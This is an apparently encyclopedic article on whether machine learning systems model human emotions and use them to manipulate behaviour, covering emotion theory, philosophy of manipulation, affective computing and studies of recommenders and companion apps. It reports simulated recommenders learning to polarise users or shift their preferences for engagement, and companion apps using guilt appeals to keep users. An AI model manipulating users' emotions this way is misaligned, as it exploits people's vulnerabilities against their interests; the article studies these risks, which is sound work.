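# Whether machine learning systems will model human emotions as statistical regularities and use them to manipulate behaviour

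## What the claim says and the ideas it rests on

Machine learning systems find patterns in data and use them to make predictions. Much of that data now comes from people, including what they type, watch, buy and skip, how quickly they answer, and when they give up. Moods presumably affect all of this. The claim is that machine learning systems will therefore come to model human emotions as statistical regularities and use those regularities to manipulate behaviour. A statistical regularity is a pattern that holds on average, whatever its cause. For instance, people who are sad might write shorter replies. The claim draws on the psychology of emotion, the philosophy of manipulation, and affective computing, a branch of computer science that Rosalind Picard of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology founded in the 1990s.

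Companion apps, which offer conversation with an artificial friend or partner, give a small example. A user types that it is time to go. The app replies "You're leaving already?", the sort of guilt appeal that De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) document in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, and the user, feeling slightly guilty, stays another ten minutes. It looks as if the app has detected the user's feelings and exploited them. It may have done much less. A single line of code that sends a reproach after every goodbye would produce the same exchange, with no model of anybody's feelings behind it. Four separate claims sit inside the story:

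- The information claim: people's behaviour carries information about their emotional states, meaning what they feel over minutes or hours. A weary goodbye differs somehow from a cheerful one, in its wording or its timing.
- The modelling claim: machine learning systems capture this information, whether or not anyone trains them on emotion labels (records of what people felt, usually their own reports or an observer's ratings).
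- The use claim: a system with an objective, a quantity that it is trained or set to increase, such as minutes of conversation, uses the information to change what people do.
- The self-knowledge claim: a far more capable system would know people better than they know themselves.

These do not always occur together. A phone could infer its owner's mood accurately and do nothing with the result. A program that answers every goodbye with a reproach may change behaviour without inferring anyone's mood. A system can also act on a correct inference without changing anyone's behaviour, so a study showing that a system predicts emotions does not establish that it uses the predictions or that using them has any effect. The self-knowledge claim, which the historian Yuval Noah Harari has made popular, goes furthest beyond present evidence when it concerns a superintelligence, an AI system that far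 exceeds the best human minds in nearly every kind of thinking.

The philosopher Lydia Farina argues in *From knowing too little to knowing too much* (2026) that accurate knowledge of emotions lets a system manipulate them reliably, which it cannot do without that knowledge. Engineers who solve the problem of accuracy may therefore create the problem of manipulation. Farina adds that a would-be manipulator benefits from recognising the target's emotions before the attempt and again afterwards, to see whether it worked. A companion app can check more simply, by recording whether the user stayed.

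### What an emotion is

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Emotion* (2018) separates the components of an emotion using the example of a hiker who meets a grizzly bear. The hiker judges the bear dangerous, has an unpleasant feeling and feels an urge to run. The hiker's heart speeds up, eyelids rise, jaw drops and attention narrows to the bear. The entry describes a long dispute about which of these components is essential. William James thought that fear was the awareness of the bodily changes. Others identify fear with the judgement of danger, or with the readiness to flee.

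A machine can make predictions without resolving that dispute. It has no direct access to the feeling and needs sensors to measure the heartbeat, but cameras, microphones and keyboards record expression and action quite well. Its success depends on whether the components are correlated strongly enough for it to infer the rest from the observable ones.

Psychologists often describe emotional states by two dimensions. Valence runs from unpleasant to pleasant, and arousal from calm to activated. On James Russell's 1980 circular map of these dimensions, "serene" is pleasant and calm, "excited" is pleasant and activated, and "depressed" is unpleasant and fairly calm. Russell and others hold that people are always somewhere on this map, even when they would not say they were having an emotion. But fear and anger lie almost side by side on it because both are unpleasant and activated, so a system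 would need more than these two dimensions to tell a frightened customer from a furious one.

Basic emotion theory, which is disputed, grew out of work by Silvan Tomkins and Paul Ekman. It holds that evolution equipped humans with a small set of emotion programs. Ekman's original list had six: happiness, sadness, anger, fear, disgust and surprise. According to the theory, triggering a program sets off changes in the face, the voice, the nervous system and behaviour. If this is right, each basic emotion should have its own bodily signature, roughly the same in everyone.

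Psychological constructionists, among them Russell and Lisa Feldman Barrett, deny that such signatures exist. On their view, people construct emotions in the moment from ingredients that are not specific to emotion. In Barrett's version, to be afraid is to categorise a state of high arousal and high displeasure under the concept "fear". Anger in a meeting and anger in traffic may then have little in common besides the name. The evidence on faces gives this side some support. *Professional actors demonstrate variability, not stereotypical expressions, when portraying emotional states* (2021) cites a meta-analysis that found an average correlation of only 0.31 between the expected facial configurations and the matching emotions. Defenders of basic emotions answer that people mask and regulate what they show, that emotions blend, and that laboratory stimuli may be too weak to trigger the full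 response. Some have also given up the idea of a fixed cascade, and say that a basic emotion produces an urge which learning and self-control then turn into many different actions.

The two theories have different consequences for a machine that learns from averages. If Ekman is right, an engineer can pool data from thousands of people, extract the signature of anger and use it to recognise anger in a stranger. Departures from the signature are noise, and with enough signals much of it cancels out. If Barrett is right, the average angry face may resemble few actual angry faces, because it combines instances that differ in kind. Data from more strangers would not help much, because the system would need to know the person and the situation.

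The modelling claim is compatible with constructionism. Constructionists accept that expressions, actions and feelings can correlate, though they deny that emotions are the hidden causes of expressions and actions. A machine learning model can infer a latent variable, a quantity that nobody observes directly but that helps predict what people do observe, even if no single thing in the brain corresponds to it. A system with enough data on one person can also learn that person's regularities rather than those of people in general.

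Picard's group tried this early on, in an experiment described in *Affective Computing: Challenges*. One person wore four skin-surface sensors for several weeks, and an algorithm sorted the readings into eight emotions with 81% accuracy, where random guessing would give 12.5%. Readings for the same emotion on different days could differ more than readings for different emotions on the same day, so the group had to build algorithms to cope with the variation. A constructionist would expect this kind of variation. Picard warned against treating the 81% figure as evidence of a general ability to recognise emotions, because the program only had to choose among eight options for one person.

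The group later stopped using emotion names for some purposes. It tried to distinguish the state people are in when all is going well with the computer from the state they are in when the software annoys them. Each state may be a mixture of several emotions with no agreed name, but that hardly matters for reducing frustration. A system built to exploit frustration could also work without naming it.

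Averages are also more useful than they seem when one system deals with very many people. *How emotion is experienced and expressed in multiple cultures* (2024) found that facial responses to a video predicted people's average experience of it very well, although individuals varied a great deal. The average may be enough for a business. Suppose a reproach after every goodbye keeps eight users in a hundred who would otherwise have left, and drives two away for good. If the eight are worth more than the two, the reproach is profitable, and neither the company nor its software has to identify which eight they are. Manipulating one particular person is much harder, and the constructionist's doubts matter there.

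### Persuasion and manipulation

Researchers at Google DeepMind use "persuasion" broadly, to mean any influence aimed at changing a person's beliefs or behaviour. Manipulation is persuasion that bypasses or weakens a person's capacity to reason, whereas rational persuasion offers facts and reasons for the person to examine. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) distinguish manipulation from coercion, which forcibly restricts a person's options, and from nudging, which changes how the options are presented. They treat deception, which is deliberately causing false beliefs, as a special case of manipulation.

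Getting around someone's reasoning is harder to define. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) reviews several attempts. Taken literally, bypassing reason means something like the popular idea of subliminal advertising, in which a message changes behaviour without any deliberation. Very little influence works like that. Guilt trips and nagging certainly do not, because the target keeps deliberating.

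Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum defend a looser version, which equates manipulation with hidden influence. Guilt trips are again a difficult case, because the target usually notices them. But software can hide its objective even when the user can read every word it produces. In *The Hidden Puppet Master*, Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026) imagine a user who tells a chatbot about feeling alone, when the chatbot's owner has secretly set it to increase dependence. The chatbot offers to be the one place the user comes to, and the user has no reason to suspect the objective behind the offer.

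Robert Noggle defines manipulation as trying to make someone's mental states, such as beliefs, desires and emotions, fall short of the standards that apply to them. A belief should be true, attention should go to what is relevant, and an emotion should fit the situation. This account covers the companion app, because the user's guilt at abandoning it is misplaced if, as is ordinarily assumed, the app has no feelings to hurt. The account does less well with nagging and emotional blackmail, which can wear people down without giving them any faulty belief or feeling. In *Interpersonal Manipulation*, Michael Klenk grants that the account covers many standard cases but rejects it.

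Klenk instead proposes that manipulation is careless influence, in which the manipulator does not care whether the method shows people any reason to do what the manipulator wants. This requires no plan to deceive, which makes the idea attractive for describing machines. An algorithm that tries out many notifications and keeps those that hold users longest may settle on messages that anyone would call manipulative if a person had chosen them, yet it has no human-like intentions. Philosophers have replied that manipulation needs no intent, that the algorithm does not manipulate because it lacks intent, that it manipulates only in a loose sense, or that the fault lies with designers who took too little care.

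The accounts disagree about appeals that are both true and emotional. A graphic warning on a cigarette packet may give a smoker no new information, and it works through fear and disgust. If every non-rational influence is manipulation, then so is this warning, and so is a parent asking a child to imagine being punched, which few people would accept. Noggle's test is more sensible here. It doesn't count the warning as manipulation, because fear of a real and serious danger is fitting. Suppose the companion app truthfully says, "You told me yesterday that talking helped." The warm feeling this produces may be quite appropriate. On Klenk's account, the message could still be manipulative if the system picked it only because it keeps people talking and would have picked a falsehood that worked better. Whether a message is manipulative can therefore depend on how it was selected, even when the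 wording is identical.

For software, the most workable definition of manipulation is persuasion that works by bypassing or weakening a person's reasoning, for example by exploiting an emotional vulnerability. This definition doesn't require intent, but neither the text of a message nor its success is enough to identify a case. An experiment can show that people changed their minds without showing how the persuasion worked, which is why Akbulut and colleagues call their measure of changed beliefs and behaviour "persuasive efficacy". They also separate the harm of the process, which interferes with someone's deliberation whatever the result, from the harm of the outcome, which occurs only if the attempt succeeds and the change is bad for the person. The European Union's AI Act focuses mainly on outcomes, banning manipulative techniques when they cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm.

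### Affective computing and the worry about behavioural data

*Affective Computing* (Picard, 1997), the book that set out the field, defined it as "computing that relates to, arises from, or deliberately influences emotions." Influence was therefore part of the field from the start. Picard's case for the field was that emotion governs much of what people do. "Emotion pulls the levers of our lives", Picard wrote, arguing that laws and rules alone cannot explain or predict human behaviour. Picard (2010) recalled that colleagues had at first laughed at the idea.

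Much of the early work aimed to make computers less infuriating, and it showed that a machine can respond usefully to an emotion without having one. The Macintosh of the time displayed a smiling face when it started up, and hardly anyone thought it was happy. Picard's *Affective Computing for HCI* describes a test with 70 users in which a program assessed how frustrated people were and responded sympathetically through a plain text box, without a face, a voice or the word "I". Their behaviour afterwards suggested significantly less frustration than in two control conditions. None of the four claims requires a machine to feel anything, so being certain that machines never will is not a reason to reject any of them.

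Critics objected early. MIT News listed invasion of privacy among the concerns in 1997, and Picard's book devoted a chapter to ethical problems and undesirable uses. Picard rejected the charge that detecting and manipulating emotions is always wrong, replying that people do it to one another all the time and often kindly, as when someone plays music to cheer up a friend, but conceded that the same techniques could mislead customers or soothe feelings that people would do better to keep. The reply is fair up to a point, but a company that earns money for every minute of use may lack a friend's usual concern for what the other person would want.

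The later worry is more about scale and data than about sensors on the skin. Privacy International's *Affective computing provides new frontier in user manipulation* describes how, by 2016, the next step for data-driven personalisation (fitting messages and choices to what a company knows or infers about one person) seemed to be devices that analyse and influence their owners' feelings through face, voice and body. Even without such devices, companies can use detailed records of behaviour to build environments around individuals that, as Shen and colleagues note, people cannot easily notice or contest. Picard's volunteer had to put on four sensors every morning, whereas the clicks of someone scrolling through a feed carry traces of their mood and also show what worked to influence them.

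## The theoretical argument: from prediction to influence

According to the theoretical argument, a system trained on records of behaviour to meet an objective can come to manipulate emotions even though nobody designed it to. A model predicts behaviour better if it represents the user's mood. A system that picks the best action for each prediction will then treat people differently depending on their mood. If its objective also counts future behaviour, changing the user's mood can improve its score. Each step adds assumptions, so the conclusion is less certain than the starting point.

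### Compression and the hidden mood

A predictor gives a probability to each thing that might happen next. In information theory, recording an event with probability p takes −log₂ p bits, so a good predictor is also a good compressor. A coin flip takes 1 bit. An event forecast at 90% takes 0.152 bits if it happens and 3.322 if it doesn't. Language models learn to predict text by minimising this number of bits.

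Suppose someone makes ten small choices on a phone each evening, such as whether to send a long or short reply and whether to watch or skip a comedy. Over many evenings, each choice goes either way half the time, so a predictor that treats the choices as unrelated needs 10 bits to record them. Suppose also that the person is in a good mood on half of the evenings and a bad mood on the rest, and that knowing the mood makes each choice 90% predictable. Recording the mood takes 1 bit. Each choice then takes 0.9 × 0.152 + 0.1 × 3.322 = 0.469 bits on average, so the whole evening takes 1 + 10 × 0.469 = 5.69 bits.

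The predictor can infer a person's mood from their choices, even if nobody records it. One short reply raises the probability of a bad mood from 50% to 90%, and a skipped comedy then raises it to 98.8%. After that, the forecasts are nearly as accurate as they would be if the mood had been recorded. Without any emotion labels or a word for the mood, the model represents it as a number that rises after short replies and skipped comedies and changes the forecast for everything else.

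The meaning of that number is less clear. Anything that moves the ten choices together would save the same bits, including tiredness or a cracked screen that makes typing harder. Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, imagine two students who click on the same three articles about student politics. Alice clicks because she is interested in politics, and Bob because his friends are in the photographs. Their records are identical, and the difference shows only when the system offers them something else, such as an article on federal politics. *Recommended Selves* (2026) revives an older form of this objection from the economist Amartya Sen, who argued in the 1970s that inferring preferences requires introspection and discussion as well as choices. The objection applies more to feeds than to chatbots, since people discuss themselves with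 chatbots at length.

Brains are also noisy, and moods may affect behaviour only slightly. If a mood moved the probability of each choice from 50% to 55%, knowing it would save about 0.007 bits per choice, and it would take nearly 140 choices in the same mood to save the one bit needed to record it. Noise therefore means that the predictor needs more behaviour to infer the mood, but it doesn't make the inference impossible. Someone who scrolls past several hundred posts in an hour may well supply enough, though if their mood changes every ten minutes, the predictor might never detect it.

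*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) comes closest to testing this on a recommender, a system that chooses which items to show people. The researchers simulated users with hidden preferences and gave a model only the lists of items on offer and the items each user picked. After training on 7,500 sequences of ten choices, the model estimated the preferences almost as well as a calculation that had full knowledge of how the simulated users worked. This is good evidence that choices alone can carry enough information to recover a hidden state, but weaker evidence that a predictor would learn to estimate that state unprompted, because the researchers gave the model the rule for how preferences lead to choices and designed it to output preferences.

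### Choosing with the hidden mood

Decision theory supplies a standard rule for turning an estimate of someone's mood into an action. For each available action a, go through the states s that the person might be in, multiply the probability of each state by the value of the action in that state, and add up the results. Then take the action with the largest total:

choose the a that maximises Σₛ P(s | data) × value(s, a)

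The objective defines the value. For a companion app, the value might be 1 if the user stays and 0 if the user leaves. The user's welfare is part of the value only if someone includes it in the objective.

Suppose 20% of an app's users are lonely. When users say goodbye, a plain message keeps 20% of them, lonely or not. A guilt appeal keeps 50% of the lonely users but only 10% of the rest, who find it irritating. The app may also be able to detect loneliness, perhaps from wording and timing, with 80% accuracy in both groups.

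| Information about loneliness | Who gets the guilt appeal | Share of all users who stay |
|---|---|---|
| None | Nobody | 20% |
| None | Everybody | 18% |
| A signal that is right 80% of the time | The 32% whom it flags as lonely | 23.2% |
| Perfect | The 20% who are lonely | 26% |

The plain message keeps more users when the app has no information about them, but with the signal, the app can keep even more by using guilt on the users it flags. If p is the chance that a particular user is lonely, guilt keeps that user with probability 0.5p + 0.1(1 − p), which exceeds the plain message's 0.2 once p passes 25%. Among flagged users p is 50%, so guilt works better on them overall even though half of them aren't lonely. Out of a million users, the policy keeps 48,000 lonely people who would otherwise have left and loses 16,000 others whom the plain message would have kept.

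The signal can be much less accurate than this and still be useful, because with these numbers anything that is right more than about 57% of the time does better than ignoring loneliness. A detector could therefore be worth installing even if it were too inaccurate for a psychologist to use in diagnosis.

*Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) states the general principle. It represents a system's situation as a causal influence diagram, in which arrows connect the system's decision, the outcome it maximises and the relevant facts about the world. A fact has "value of information" if the best achievable result improves when the decision can depend on that fact. In the example, perfect knowledge of loneliness improves the best achievable result by six percentage points.

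They also define a "response incentive", which exists when every optimal policy responds to a fact, whether or not the system observes it. In their example, a university predicts applicants' grades from the high schools they attended. The system never sees an applicant's race, but race affects which school a student attends, and the school affects the grades, so every optimal predictor responds to race. An app might respond to loneliness in the same way, through typing speed. If loneliness changes how fast people type, and typing speed helps predict who will keep using the app, the app will treat lonely people differently even if it stores nothing about loneliness.

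However, information is useful only if it would change the choice. If the guilt appeal had kept 25% of the users who aren't lonely, it would have beaten the plain message for everybody, and the signal would have been useless. Plenty of manipulation may need no such signal, like the reproach after every goodbye. A designer could easily find a crude message that works on nearly everyone before finding one whose effect depends on mood.

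A learning system can also choose actions directly from behavioural cues, without representing the emotion behind them. A multi-armed bandit, an algorithm that tries several options and gradually favours those with the best results, might learn to send guilt-inducing messages after a user gives two short replies past midnight. Whether this counts as modelling an emotion is partly a matter of definition, but a system that represents the user's mood might still work after the user switches to voice messages, when a rule based on short replies would fail.

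### Changing the mood

So far the example has treated the user's loneliness as fixed. Suppose the app can also spend an evening criticising the user's friends. The user leaves at once, annoyed, but is lonely from then on. If the objective covers only tonight, this is a bad move because it gives up a 20% chance that the user stays. Extending the same objective to two evenings makes it the better move, with 0 + 0.5 expected stays against 0.2 + 0.2. Over thirty evenings, it yields 14.5 expected stays against 6. The calculation assumes that the loneliness lasts and that guilt keeps working, and both assumptions are doubtful.

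Reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error to maximise its total reward over many steps, extends the horizon in this way. Everitt and colleagues give a test for when it could lead a system to steer people. A system can have an "instrumental control incentive" over a variable only if the diagram has a path of arrows from the decision through that variable to the reward. In a recommender, the posts affect the user's opinions and the opinions affect the clicks, so the path exists. Everitt and colleagues also suggest that a more emotional user's clicks may be easier to predict, in which case posts that stir up strong emotions could raise the click rate. The diagram doesn't show how strong the incentive is or whether a given algorithm would learn to act on it.

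A one-step predictor should be safe from this, because its score depends only on the current prediction. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) examined how reliable that protection is in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*. Their first example is a recommender scored on how accurately it predicts clicks. It can raise its score by predicting better or by making its audience easier to predict, either by changing people's interests or by driving away unpredictable users. They call the incentive to change the audience "hidden" when the algorithm does not act on it.

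In one of their tests, a learner plays a game against its own previous move. Defecting earns half a point more now, while cooperating earns a full point more on the next move. A learner whose reward covers only the current move should always defect, and the basic learner did. The researchers then added population-based training, which runs many copies of the learner and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. Many learners then cooperated, although each was still learning only from its current reward. This was probably because the cooperating copies were collecting the benefits of their own earlier moves when the selection took place. Q-learning, another short-sighted method, failed the test in three out of five runs without any selection.

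A company that tries twenty versions of an app and keeps the one with the best figures after a month is selecting in a similar way, even if every version is built to win only the next click. Krueger and colleagues also built a toy news recommender in which showing an article always increased readers' interest in its topic. With population-based training, the recommender became accurate sooner and changed readers' interests faster and further. Because the researchers had written the influence into the environment, the result doesn't show how malleable real readers are. Rotating the learners among different audiences, so that none benefited from its own earlier influence, largely fixed the problem in the game but did not work well in the recommender.

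Kasirzadeh and Evans studied the long-horizon case. They define a recommender as exploiting "user tampering" if it makes at least one recommendation that it would not have made after the same training in a world where recommendations had no effect on users' later preferences. In their simulation, each user received 30 political articles, one at a time, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. The simulation made partisan users more likely to click on their own side's articles after seeing the other side's, an effect loosely based on research about polarisation on social media.

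With left-wing users, the system learned to spend roughly the first quarter of the session trying out centrist and left-wing articles, which revealed the user's leaning. In the second quarter it showed mainly right-wing articles, which a strongly left-wing user initially had only a 10% chance of clicking. For the rest of the session it showed left-wing articles, which the user now clicked more often. It did the reverse with right-wing users. It showed centrists, who could not be polarised in the simulation, the articles they liked.

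A much simpler policy, which recommended at random for the first third and then stuck to the most successful source, earned similar rewards. So the manipulation added very little reward, yet the system learned it again each time Kasirzadeh and Evans retrained it. This counts against the view that manipulation will appear only where the profits are large. It also suggests that a company might sometimes avoid manipulation without giving up much.

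The simulation by Carroll and colleagues shows the harm to users more clearly. Their long-horizon recommender scored 7.49 on engagement, against 5.71 for a short-sighted one, and it drove users' preferences towards a single region. When the researchers scored the same recommendations by users' initial preferences, the long-horizon system got −0.08 and the short-sighted one 1.99. The short-sighted system also changed preferences, but less. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that they set up the environment to reward manipulation, which won't be true everywhere. Simulated people also change in whatever way the programmer decides, so systems trained on real people's responses, discussed later, are a harder test of the argument.

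### Better objectives and wary users

An obvious reply is that companies should reward something better than clicks. *Causally-Informed Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Emotion-Aware Social Media Recommendation* (2025) observes that most reinforcement-learning recommenders are trained on measures such as clicks and viewing time, and often neglect satisfaction and emotional stability. *Recommended Selves* adds that behaviour is a poor guide to second-order desires, or desires about what to desire. It cites an experiment on digital addiction in which 78% of participants set themselves binding limits and kept them through the final weeks, even without an incentive. An objective that counted satisfaction over months would presumably give the guilt appeal a low score if people came to regret the evenings they lost to it.

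But a system can change what satisfies a person. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) replaces the usual fixed reward with one that depends on the person's current "cognitive state", which includes preferences, beliefs and emotions. In one example, a system can expose Bob to conspiracy theories, which he currently rates at −100. Once he has become a conspiracy theorist, he rates each further exposure at +100. Over more than two steps, a system that maximises the ratings Bob gives at each step will always convert him. In a milder example, Alice asks an assistant to help her eat better. If soothing her worries about her health satisfies her more than nagging does, the best policy is to soothe her, and she really does end up content. A lonely user might likewise become content because they have stopped missing other people.

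Judging outcomes by the person's original preferences causes a different problem. For example, Charlie starts using a therapy chatbot while he endorses unhealthy patterns of thought. A system that optimised for his original preferences would encourage those patterns even if he was about to question them. Carroll and colleagues compared eight definitions of what a system should maximise when preferences change. Each definition either permitted influence that people would object to or was so cautious that the system could do nothing in many settings. Making the system plan over a shorter horizon removes some incentives to influence people but can introduce others.

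Engineers can try to prevent the system's decisions from affecting its reward through the user's state, instead of looking for the right reward. Everitt and colleagues suggest rewarding the system for the clicks that a separate model predicts the user would have made before any influence, rather than for actual clicks. Kasirzadeh and Evans reply that such a model becomes outdated: someone who independently develops an interest in politics would keep getting a feed meant for a person without that interest.

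*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) generalises the idea to any "delicate" state, meaning one that is hard to write a reward for and easy to manipulate on purpose. Mood would be a natural example. The training method credits an action only with effects that do not pass through the delicate state. The trained system has no incentive to make anyone lonely, but it may still do so by accident, so the method is safe only if accidental effects are unlikely to be bad. Farquhar and colleagues note that proving that a state is stable in this way is an open problem.

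Users may also protect themselves by clicking less. *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* (Mollabagher and Naghizadeh, 2025) models a person whose opinion is a weighted average of their innate opinion, their friends' opinions and, after a click, the recommended content. Whenever the person's opinion drifts more than a set distance from the innate one, they divide their probability of clicking by a fixed factor. If the recommendations and the friends' opinions are far enough from the innate opinion, that probability shrinks to zero and the recommender loses its direct influence, though some influence still reaches the person through friends who keep clicking.

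The protection depends on users noticing that they have changed. In the model, they compare their present opinion with their innate one at every step and don't react to drift within the tolerance. People can perhaps make this comparison for a political view they remember holding, but it is harder for loneliness that has grown slightly each week, especially if they blame the winter. Optimizing over a long horizon would also favour keeping drift within the tolerance, because users who stop clicking generate no further reward.

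### The feedback loop

In the 2018 essay *What worries me about AI*, François Chollet, then an AI researcher at Google, brought these ideas together for a general audience. He argued that the danger comes from combining perception with action. A social network measures what its users do and also controls much of what they see, so it can observe their current state, adjust what it shows them, and repeat until the desired opinions or behaviour appear. Reinforcement learning is designed to solve problems of this form. The essay's conclusions, which *Algorithms at your service, not you at theirs* reproduces, cover how people feel as well as what they believe and do.

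In some of Chollet's examples, the network influences a user through other people's reactions. It could show a post expressing an unwanted view only to people who will attack it, and show a post expressing a welcome view to people who will approve, so that the user feels part of a majority. These tactics don't need a detailed model of anyone's emotions, because they rely on the fact that hostility hurts and approval is pleasant.

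Chollet lists conditions, most of which must hold before a product is a serious threat: it both perceives and acts, takes up several hours of its typical user's day, has a social side, and belongs to a business that gains from manipulation. By this test, social networks are a serious threat and online shopping recommendations are not. A companion app probably is too, since it provides the companionship itself and reads every word the user sends. Chollet proposes letting users set the objective, so that a feed might aim to teach them something or get them to log off after half an hour.

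Control theory, the branch of engineering behind thermostats and autopilots, describes the same loop more exactly. A controller estimates the present state from its sensors, compares it with a target, and acts to reduce the difference. A thermostat can keep a room at 20 degrees without a model of the insulation because each new reading lets it correct its last error. A system that steered moods could also work with a crude model if it had frequent readings. Rosenberg (2026), in *AI-powered Augmented Reality as a Threat Vector for Human Manipulation*, expects smart glasses to provide them. Rosenberg describes a short film in which a family wears such glasses in a restaurant. Each member sees a different virtual waiter, which reads their facial expressions and persuades them to order more.

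Under this theory, control also requires sensors that reveal the state, which engineers call observability, and actions that can change it, which they call controllability. A feed that measures someone's grief perfectly still cannot change it if all the feed can do is rearrange holiday photographs. Recovery limits influence too. If a change in mood fades by half each day and the feed can add at most one point a day on some scale, the mood never ends up more than two points from where it would have been, however good the controller is. Delay can also make control fail, because a controller that acts on yesterday's mood may push the wrong way today.

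The loop can also improve a system's estimates of people's preferences without changing those preferences. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) describes how a recommender that rarely shows a category gets little evidence about whether a user likes it. A temporary campaign promoting the category provides that evidence, and engagement can stay higher after the campaign ends because the updated feed fits preferences the user already had. Someone looking only at the engagement figures could easily mistake this for successful manipulation.

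### Whether behavioural data makes minds exploitable

Chollet compares human weaknesses to software flaws that never get patched. *AI Safety is Dropping the Ball on Clown Attacks*, a post on the rationality and AI forum LessWrong, goes much further and argues that records of behaviour from millions of people have already made minds hackable. Its main example is the "clown attack", which discredits an idea by having low-status people visibly promote it, so that others avoid thinking about it. The post states more than 70% confidence that such attacks are common and that governments or intelligence agencies use them deliberately. It places the burden of proof on anyone who believes that minds are safe.

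It proposes the bandit algorithm as the mechanism. Academic psychologists can run only a few studies and need a hypothesis for each. A platform can try enormous numbers of combinations of posts, measure small differences in how people scroll, and keep whatever works, without a theory of why it works. It can then apply the result to people similar to those it worked on. This part of the argument is reasonable, because random trials measure what a message causes, and the loneliness example shows how a weak signal can be profitable across a large population.

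The step from there to steering a particular person's thoughts is much bigger. Many correlations in behavioural data can't be used to influence people. Sad people may scroll slowly, but slowing down the scroll would not make them sad. The post itself quotes Mark Andrejevic, a scholar of surveillance, who wrote in 2014 that a great deal depended on whether the power to predict behaviour would become the power to manage it.

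Experiments do find ways to influence users, but they need a result that the platform can measure quickly. By the usual rule of thumb, detecting a rise from 20% to 20.2% in the share of users who stay takes about 640,000 users for each version of a message. A large platform can run that test in an afternoon. Testing a thousand combinations of posts on each of a thousand kinds of people would take some 640 billion observations. A platform with two billion daily users would need most of a year to collect them, even if every daily visit counted as an independent observation. If the result were a change in users' values that could be measured only once a year, the same tests would take three centuries. Machine learning reduces these numbers by pooling people who are alike, although according to the post, its own readers are unlike most of the people in the data.

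The evidence for actual attacks is even weaker. The post cites subjects such as the origin of Covid, where disreputable advocates put serious people off, but ideas can attract such advocates without an intelligence agency's involvement. By the post's own account, an attack is very hard to tell from this background, and a world with secret mind-steering technology would look much like one without it. Security engineers sometimes defend against attacks they cannot detect, and covering a webcam takes little effort. That is a reason to take precautions, but it doesn't support a 70% probability that the attacks are happening.

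The post and Chollet's essay also disagree about whether people can learn. Chollet calls the mind static, while the post says that clown attacks work on people until they discover the trick and learn to resist it, though a general awareness of the danger isn't enough. If people can do this, a method that worked on last year's users may work less well on this year's, and the system has to keep running new trials.

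## How well emotions can be predicted from behaviour

All of these arguments depend on behaviour revealing something useful about how people feel. Researchers can test this by recording what people do, asking them how they feel, and checking how well a model predicts the answers from the records. Models are good at predicting lasting characteristics such as age and political party, but much worse at predicting moods that come and go within a day, especially when they have no other information about the person.

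### Traits from Facebook Likes

The best-known early study, *Private traits and attributes are predictable from digital records of human behavior* (Kosinski, Stillwell and Graepel, 2013), was mostly about traits. It used data from 58,466 American volunteers who had shared their Facebook profiles through an app, many of whom had also taken psychological tests. The analysis began with a table that had a row for each person and a column for each of 55,814 things that people had Liked on Facebook, such as a band or a brand. A cell held 1 if the person had Liked the thing and 0 otherwise. The average person had 170 Likes, so nearly every cell was 0.

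Such a table is awkward to use directly, because most columns apply to very few people. The researchers therefore used singular value decomposition, which summarises columns that tend to go together in a smaller number of "components". One component might be high for people who Like country singers, pick-up trucks and fishing shops. Someone who Likes only the singers and the trucks still gets a fairly high score, so the model treats them much like someone who Likes all three. The method replaced each person's 55,814 cells with 100 scores.

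The last step was regression, which finds the weight to give each score:

predicted age = constant + weight₁ × score₁ + … + weight₁₀₀ × score₁₀₀

For yes-or-no characteristics, a similar formula gives a probability. The researchers fitted the weights on nine tenths of the volunteers, tested them on the remaining tenth, and repeated this until every tenth had been used for testing. The procedure doesn't take into account what a Like means. Liking curly fries was one of the best predictors of high intelligence, even though the two have no obvious connection.

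For yes-or-no characteristics, Kosinski and colleagues measured how often the model could tell two people apart when one came from each group. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. The model was right 95% of the time for African Americans and white Americans, 88% for gay and straight men, and 85% for Democrats and Republicans, but only 60% for whether a user's parents had stayed together until the user was 21. Fewer than 5% of the gay users had Liked an explicitly gay group, so the model relied mainly on indirect evidence to predict sexual orientation.

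The correlation between values predicted from Likes and actual values was 0.75 for age, 0.43 for the personality trait of Openness and 0.40 for Extraversion. When people took the questionnaire twice, their two Openness scores correlated at only 0.50, so Likes were nearly as informative as an earlier sitting of the same test. *Applying explainable artificial intelligence methods to models for diagnosing personal traits* cites a later meta-analysis that found similar accuracy, with correlations between social media data and the five main personality traits ranging from 0.29 to 0.40.

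Satisfaction with life was the closest measure to an emotion in the study, and the model predicted it less accurately than any other numerical characteristic, with a correlation of 0.17. Kosinski and colleagues suggest that people's answers partly reflected their mood that day, whereas their Likes had built up over a long period. They still saw a use for emotional traits in persuasion, proposing that online insurance advertisements might emphasise security to emotionally unstable people and potential threats to stable ones.

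### Moods from phones and watches

To study passing moods, researchers usually prompt people by phone several times a day to report how they feel, then try to predict each answer from earlier sensor data. Hammelrath, Rane and colleagues did this with 242 patients in Berlin who had disorders such as depression and anxiety (*Comparing personalized and population-based models for predicting momentary negative affect*, 2026). For two weeks, the patients wore a smartwatch that recorded heart rate, steps and activity, while an app tracked their location. Eight times a day, they rated feelings such as sadness, nervousness, anger and shame from 1 to 7. This produced 19,792 ratings of negative mood, each paired with sensor data from the preceding two hours.

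*Incremental Value of Smartphone Sensing for Monitoring Momentary Affect Intensity in Adults* (Zhu, Yang and Thompson, 2026) reports a similar study of 133 adults from the St Louis area who were not selected for any disorder. Phones recorded location, calls and screen use, and participants rated their negative and positive moods five times a day for two weeks.

Both teams compared their models with a simple baseline that ignores the sensor data and predicts each person's average earlier rating, so someone who averaged 4 always gets a prediction of 4. The table shows how much of the variation in later ratings each approach explained, where 0% means no better than predicting the same overall average for everybody.

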